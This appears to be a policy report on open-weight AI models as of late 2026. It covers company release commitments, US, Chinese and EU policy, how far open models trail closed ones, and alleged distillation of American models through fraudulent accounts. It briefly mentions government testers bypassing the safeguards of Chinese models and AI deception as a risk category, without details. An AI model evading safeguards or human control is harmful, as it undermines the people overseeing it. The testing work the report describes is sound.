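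At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below those levels. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), and Nvidia joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" level in, for example, biology or cybersecurity. To apply this rule to gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even that version stayed below "High", so OpenAI published the original gpt-oss weights. A few weeks earlier, it had classed ChatGPT agent, a closed system, as "High" in biology as a precaution. Publishing the weights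 of that system would have required safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model.

Meta said in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework that if a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. Meta has since revised and renamed the framework. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Glimmer specifically for open-weight release, and Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the required thresholds. Wang's separate policy keeps Meta's best models closed whether or not they would meet these thresholds.

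Zuckerberg has also promised Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether releases meet them. This would give people outside management a say for the first time. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors he finds too strict.

Amazon has promised not to deploy a model above its "critical capability" thresholds without adequate safeguards, and Nvidia has published a scheme for grading its models by risk. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the most capable models to set limits of this kind, though they don't have to publish the full document setting them out. Meta refused to sign the code. In their joint framework, Z.ai and Concordia AI address open weights more directly than any of these commitments do, asking developers to judge a release by what a capable outsider could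 turn the model into.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear to have published no comparable conditions. Moonshot clearly pays some attention to misuse, since it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. But it has not said how dangerous a model would have to be for it to withhold the weights, and its models are now the strongest that anyone can download.

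## Government support for open weights in the United States, China and Europe

Moonshot has not said what would make it withhold a model, but the Chinese government could make that decision for it. So far the US, China and the EU have all allowed and encouraged developers to publish weights. Their reasons differ, and give some idea of what would change each government's position. A government that supports open weights to compete with a rival can restrict the rival's models without changing its policy, while one that wants independence has reason to welcome good models from several countries.

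### The American advice of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study and received 332 comments, including the OpenAI submission discussed earlier. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Biden's order gave three examples of such risks: making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

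NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it chose monitoring. It judged that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) limits the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the risk grew, restricting access to models if necessary. Collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures. NTIA also wanted officials to track the lag between closed and open-weight models. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill first, officials can use the lag to estimate how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

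The agency acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with the dangerous capability. If the weights are already public, the restriction comes too late for that model. The short lag between closed and open models also leaves little time to act. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models, and few governments can notice a danger, agree on a rule and enforce it that quickly.

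NTIA presented its advice as following "longstanding U.S. government policies supporting widespread access to digital technologies". This justification is the closest any recent American policy has come to supporting open weights on principle, because it does not depend on which country's models benefit. Biden's last export rule, in January 2025, also favoured open weights. It controlled the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

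### The AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office and launched an AI Action Plan in July 2025. In the plan (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies), the administration gives three practical reasons to support open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed developer, businesses and governments can use them without sharing sensitive data, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments.

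It also says that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values". This reason applies only to American models, while the practical reasons apply to weights from any country. For example, a hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers keeps its data as private as one that runs Llama.

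The administration left the decision to release a model to its developer and promised a "supportive environment". It planned to help start-ups and academics buy computing power without long contracts, to expand a pilot programme that gives researchers access to chips and data, and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. None of these measures would pay anyone to train an open-weight model at the frontier. The plan's passage on open models doesn't mention misuse, which had been central to NTIA's inquiry a year earlier. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

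Some officials already worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, and Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes the plan's support for open models as unexpected. Two people who worked on the plan later took different sides. David Sacks, a co-author, defended open models against restrictions in 2026. Dean Ball, who, according to the think tank CEPA, drafted the plan, had by then moved to OpenAI and was discussing ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models.

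### Washington's response to Kimi K3

The administration could easily support both open weights and American leadership while it expected American open models to catch up, but Kimi K3 made that harder. In 2025, officials had stopped several plans to restrict Chinese models, including more than the trade blacklist and the liability rule described earlier. Axios reports that two security offices had considered publishing a warning about Chinese labs, and that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies proposed banning open-source models. The source is unnamed and also criticised the proposed restrictions, so this claim deserves some caution.

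In July 2026 the discussion reached the administration's top officials, including Bessent at the Treasury, Howard Lutnick at the Commerce Department and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They considered sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times had also reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. After protests from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the administration backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive.

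Meanwhile, officials criticised Moonshot without criticising open weights. Kratsios, the White House adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but that covert distillation on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting only for companies whose conduct amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In principle, this standard concerns how a developer trained a model, so it would apply equally to closed models. But it would still allow Washington to act against the leading Chinese open-weight developers one at a time. A later section examines how much distillation has helped them.

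Diplomacy gave the administration another reason to wait, so its restraint does not prove that it values openness. An interagency committee had recommended blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the White House held off before Trump's visit to China, according to a Reuters report that TechRadar summarised in June. Industry officials had expected no harsh measures before Xi visited Washington in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) confirms that the government still had not blacklisted the Chinese open-weight developers by 15 October, after Xi's visit.

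### Support for American open weights

The administration took several smaller steps instead. The table separates their effects on American and Chinese open-weight models.

| Step in 2026 | American open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing framework, 4 August | Exempt from review before release | Also outside the framework |
| Genesis Open Models Initiative, 7 August | The Energy Department helps develop models for science | No support |
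| DeepSeek order, public on 19 October | No effect | Civilian federal agencies may not buy or use DeepSeek's products |
| Disclosure idea, reported in November | No effect | Companies would have to say publicly that they use them |

The testing framework followed a June executive order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. According to American reports cited by Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. An open-weight model might need review later if its capabilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the document explicitly states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

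The exemption contradicts the case for limits, because nobody can recall public weights. It does little harm for now, since even Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind. It would become a serious omission if the administration achieved its aim of making American open models competitive.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework is consistent with that view, since it doesn't restrict Chinese models either. Bessent had said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

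The Genesis initiative gives open weights more direct support. The Department of Energy (2026) is working with Arcee, a start-up, on a first model called Genesis-Science-1, and has asked companies, universities and laboratories to contribute data and models. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that government laboratories may need to run a model on their own systems, keep one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field. The Action Plan gives the same practical reasons, which would apply even if China had no AI industry. But the initiative also aims to increase the supply of American models.

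Support for open weights has not reached every part of the government. In August, the White House published a national security technology strategy that names 15 critical areas, including AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages, although it lists cryptocurrency and brain-computer interfaces. The White House describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission shows at most that open weights were not a priority for the people who wrote the strategy.

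### The DeepSeek order and the disclosure idea

In October the US government made public its first formal restriction in this dispute, a ban on DeepSeek. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the ban covers civilian federal agencies. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, so officials had acted against DeepSeek inside the government while they were still arguing about the private market.

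*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the government cited "multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the possibility that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. The concern about data is reasonable for DeepSeek's app and API, but it does not apply when an agency runs the weights on its own computers. The remaining worry in that case is that the model might behave badly in ways that tests miss. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised to take "all necessary measures" against actions that seriously harmed Chinese interests (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

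American companies can still use DeepSeek and other Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). Officials hoped to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. Disclosure might also have embarrassed the government, because Reuters had found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

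Disclosure could help security, because if researchers found a hidden flaw in Qwen, a public record would show which services it affected. But American models can have hidden flaws too, so a security rule would cover every model. Limiting the rule to Chinese models mainly serves to reduce their market share.

Some members of Congress want to go further. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China call open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compare it with Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through rural American networks until Congress had to pay billions to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. China cannot switch off a downloaded model, and a company can usually replace one faster than a phone network can replace its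 radio masts. But users depend on the Chinese developer for the next version, which it could keep closed or sell on worse terms. The committees say efforts to make money from these models have already begun, and the stricter licence for Kimi K3 is consistent with that.

The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which they say does not yet exist at the price and performance customers want. Hedlin's plan for this is the most ambitious. The government would promise in advance to pay American labs tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that met set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery, so taxpayers would lose nothing if no lab succeeded. The plan would tie support to safety, which the administration has not done. Hedlin also wants closed labs to sell American open-weight developers the right to distill their models. He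 adds that the United States would find it easier to agree on safety rules with China if it had strong open-weight models, because both countries would then be giving something up.

Rivalry with China is therefore the strongest influence on American policy. A purely practical policy would treat Qwen and Llama alike, but the administration increasingly treats them differently. The main obstacle to a ban has been the fear, shared by Sacks and several large technology companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic would dominate the market. That fear is partly based on principle, though the companies also have a financial interest.

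### China's two demands

On 17 July 2026, a day after K3 appeared in Moonshot's apps, Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai that is the clearest official support for openness from any of these governments. "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," he said, in Webster's translation (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights regardless of the risks.

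Webster disagrees. Xi offered four views on AI development, and immediately followed the one on openness with a demand to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. This pairing has a long history in Chinese policy. Xi said in 2014 that development and security depend on each other, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis" on both. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, when it referred to sharing technology more generally.

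Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control, and has not decided how to balance them. This seems right, since Xi's wording could justify either releasing a new model or banning its release. The government's actions are more informative. It has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Officials must have considered the risks acceptable, or at least not bad enough to intervene.

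Webster suggests several benefits that Beijing may have weighed against the risks. Open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, which may improve China's image and bring customers to its cloud companies. They also put pressure on American labs' prices at a time when Washington is trying to hold back China's AI industry through chip controls. Chinese labs have too few chips to serve every user while training new models, so they benefit when other companies run the models. These are reasons of industrial policy and rivalry, and Beijing could withdraw its support for openness if the benefits fade.

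The Chinese government probably adopted open release after companies had started it, rather than designing it from the beginning. The House committees go further than Webster and call it a deliberate state strategy, and state money and policy do support Chinese AI companies. But Moonshot and Z.ai began publishing their best models only after DeepSeek had shown how much attention this brought. DeepSeek's founder had given culture and recruitment as the reasons for his company's choice.

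Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to crack down on open models for fear that dissidents would use them. The dissident in Gladstein's example could ask a local model for advice, but to reach many people in China she would have to use platforms that verify her identity and monitor what she posts. Developers also build some political censorship into the weights. The strongest models need expensive hardware, which few private citizens could assemble unnoticed.

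Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. A downloaded Chinese model can be used to attack a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. In July, British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, which may help explain why Beijing had not acted. On this view, Chinese policy could change quickly after a serious attack in China, or once a Chinese lab trained a model as good at hacking as the strongest American ones.

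The Chinese government appears to be preparing rules. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day. The standards could include tests before release, which would matter more for open weights than any measures after release. The standards could just as well apply mainly to companies that offer AI services inside China, as much of the country's existing regulation does.

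### What the EU exempts

The European Union is the only one of the three with a detailed law that treats open models differently. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 exempts developers of open models from two of these duties: writing detailed technical documentation for regulators, and supplying similar information to companies that build on the model. Open-model developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

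To qualify, a developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A licence that limits commercial use does not count, as Meta's case showed. A developer who qualifies must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, which is the part of their work that open-weight developers disclose least.

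The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate allows six operations for each active parameter and each training token, two to process the token and four to work out how the weights should change:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

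For DeepSeek V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model used all 405 billion of its parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold, but V3 did better on most tests. Because the threshold is based on computation, an efficient developer can stay below it with a more capable model. The European Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Kimi K3 would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3 used, so it very probably exceeds the threshold.

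Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but these two duties are poorly suited to open weights. A developer often cannot see incidents on other people's machines, and protection against theft serves little purpose once anyone can download the model for free. The duty to reduce risks is more important, because it has little effect unless the developer meets it before publication. The Act does not forbid anyone to publish such a model.

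Industrial policy explains much of this. In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers justify the special treatment on the grounds that open software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. During the final negotiations in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Supporters of open source also won exemptions, but lawmakers did not extend them to the models they considered most dangerous. The EU's rules are therefore closer than the American framework to Amodei's position that open and closed models above some level should face the same tests.

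### Europe's interest in independence

European governments have another reason to favor open weights, which is that a decision in Washington can't cut off access to a model already downloaded. Most of the strongest closed models are American, so a European hospital or ministry that relies on one can lose access if the US government orders it. In June 2026, for example, an American order took two of Anthropic's models offline, as a later section describes.

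The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European technology, with a focus on open-source AI. The EU also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for all the EU's official languages. With a budget of €37.4 million, the project is unlikely to produce a model near the frontier.

That leaves Europe dependent on foreign developers' willingness to release each new generation of models. Mistral publishes strong models, but Amazon's comparison placed Mistral Large 4 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on every test shown earlier. American weights can come with conditions, and Llama 4's licence excluded companies based in the EU. The best open weights are Chinese, which is why Alibaba's chairman could tell an Italian audience that open source was Europe's route to independence. European governments therefore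 have more reason than the US government to want open weights from everywhere, and they would lose more if either China or the United States stopped releasing them.

The United Kingdom is outside the EU and has no comparable law, so its position must be inferred from what its institutions do. AISI tests the leading open-weight models, including K3, which it tested with its American counterpart. CEPA reports that AISI easily bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards of Chinese open models. The government also uses open models. In July 2025 it announced a fellowship, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta, that brings engineers into government to build tools with open models such as Llama, including for work too sensitive to send to an outside company. The same month, Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described American open-source AI as a possible opportunity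 for middle powers like the UK. Britain's public work on open weights has focused mainly on security, but security concerns have so far led to testing rather than restrictions.

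## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA wanted officials to track, roughly indicates how much warning they have before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability. Estimates made since late 2025 range from two to ten months, mostly because people have measured different things.

### How to compute the lag

Take an open-weight model's score on a test and the date its weights came out. Then find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates:

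*lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with at least that score*

GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in data that yaroslavvb collected on 17 June. The first closed model to reach 51 was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 trailed it by 3.4 months.

The 3.4 months measures only how long it took to match a level that closed models had already reached, so it doesn't show how far Z.ai was from having the best model. Claude Fable 5 had already come out on 9 June and scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2. Nobody can measure the lag behind Fable 5 until an open-weight model matches it. On the Progress Index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3 fell short of Fable 5 in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. An official who had treated 3.4 months as a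 forecast would have expected that to happen around 20 September.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the next strong release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka's figures for earlier models are 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, all measured on release day, when each model's lag is smallest.

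### Estimates from two months to ten

| Estimate | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, average since January | 4 months |
| LessWrong study, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong study, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
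| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. In October 2025 the best open-weight models were about 7 points behind on average, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026 the gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the gap looks wider in points than a lag of "four months" suggests.

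The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. At 151.6, the first closed model to match it is Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. At 148.4, it would be GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier. At 159.3, K2.6 would be about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. Errors in the index probably affect many models in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this range implies. Still, the increase in the lag from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models were falling further behind.

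People also disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk over time. yaroslavvb finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. The LessWrong study finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The findings conflict partly because yaroslavvb scores every model on the same current tests. Models from 2024 do so badly on these tests that their order is unreliable, and V3 had no reasoning mode to help it. R1, released less than a month after V3, was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

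SemiAnalysis avoids this problem by using different tests for three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each period, it measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. An updated R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period. But the trend rests on only three points, and the last depends on a judgement about where the agents period began. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it.

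Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated such trends to predict that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on that date, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day.

### Public and private tests

The LessWrong study draws on 17 benchmarks. For most of them, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag on private benchmarks, whose questions are not publicly available, was nearly twice the lag on public ones.

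The most likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. That would also explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up with closed models on public programming tests but not on Amazon's private ones. A developer can, for example, build practice tasks that closely resemble a test and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. Closed labs can do this too, but Chinese labs have more to gain from good scores.

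Some of the difference may come from how the private tests work. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host's faulty setup can lower the score. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result. Some private tests are also not entirely private; OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. These problems would all make the lag look longer than it is, so eight to ten months may be somewhat too high.

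But private benchmarks may also overstate how good open-weight models are. Most contain tasks that a program can mark, which developers find easiest to train on. Closed labs have more paying customers and learn from what goes wrong in ordinary work. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis chose, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5, partly for the software around it.

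The Agent Arena leaderboard ranks models by signs of success or failure in real users' sessions, such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that, after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall. By contrast, only one model had beaten it on the Artificial Analysis index.

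Tests of less familiar skills give figures in between. Epoch AI puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyber tasks. A company deciding whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one should probably rely on the longer estimates. Someone preparing defences against dangerous capabilities has reason to plan for the shorter ones, because a dangerous skill may be one that developers train for heavily, as they do for programming.

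### Models that closed labs have not released

All of these estimates start from a closed model's public release, but its developer had the model earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to SemiAnalysis. For Fable 5, SemiAnalysis assumes that training of the related Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 almost nine months after Anthropic finished training a model of that strength. Open-weight developers also need time between training and release, so this comparison slightly exaggerates their delay.

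The extra months help only people who know about the model. A government that tests closed models before release can start preparing then, but a hospital that learns of a new capability from the launch announcement has only the public lag to prepare.

### Why the lag stays short

Reproducing an advance is easier than making it first. OpenAI had to find out whether training a model to reason at length would work. Other labs knew from o1 that it did, and DeepSeek's publication of R1's training method saved them much of the remaining work. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, and the others work out what it did and catch up.

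Training to a given level also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's data include estimates of the arithmetic operations used in training:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Within seven months, Moonshot matched xAI's Grok 4 using about 1/86 of the computation. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI probably didn't use its chips very efficiently, but even if the figure is five times too high, Moonshot used far less computation. Better designs and data account for some of the difference, and distillation may also have contributed.

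AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, cites a former Alibaba engineer on the economics of training Chinese models on American models' answers. An American model answers a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model.

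### The allegations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

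Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

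The US government went further in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

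The advisory gives little evidence that outsiders can check, and some of its details are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. Those models came out in August and September 2025, more than six months after R1, so their answers could only have gone into later updates. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, but that is an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone train on its output. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only near the end of training, because K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5, which was offline for nearly three weeks of that time.

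China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that American firms had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private talks in July, when they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

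The ministry is right that distillation also happens in the other direction. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Moonshot's terms allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. None of the replies addresses the fraudulent accounts.

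### How much distillation contributes

Nobody has publicly measured how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in how much credit distillation gets.

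Anthropic's counts of the labs' exchanges don't measure how much the labs' models improved. Volume is a poor guide to that improvement, because the last stages of training need far less data than the earlier ones. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, a rough guess, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to about 7 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples, and Moonshot's exchanges would supply more than four times as many.

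Properly measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers. DeepSeek ran a small version of this experiment for R1, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A copy trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on AIME 2024, while one trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%. Distillation probably helps less when a very large model is already close to its teacher, but no lab has published that comparison.

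Several independent writers think the official claims about distillation go too far. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects' reply to Anthropic, describes present-day distillation as one form of synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model. All large labs use synthetic data, and a lab that loses access to one teacher model can use another. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects more developers to use open-weight models as teachers, which would make it harder to attribute a model's abilities to Claude or GPT.

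The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether blocking distillation would stop Chinese labs' progress. After Kimi K3, no Chinese release made much of an impression for about two months, and American labs had meanwhile strengthened their defences against distillation. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, reports that many people took the lull as proof that Chinese labs could not advance without American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3, which counts against the claim that blocking distillation would stop progress entirely. Distillation may still contribute a lot, since Moonshot may have used answers it had collected earlier or found ways around the new defences, and two months is a short time between major models.

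### What could widen the lag

If open-weight models fall further behind, the most likely cause is that their developers have less computing power. The labs with the most chips have produced most of the important advances, including reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. These labs can try more ideas and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Other labs have kept up mostly by copying, which works only as long as they can afford to repeat what the leaders did.

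American chip controls are meant to make that harder, and the US government announced further restrictions on 16 November. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that the short lag is not evidence that they have failed, because Chinese progress relies partly on distillation, and distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. That is plausible for training a model on the collected answers, but generating those answers uses the American company's chips.

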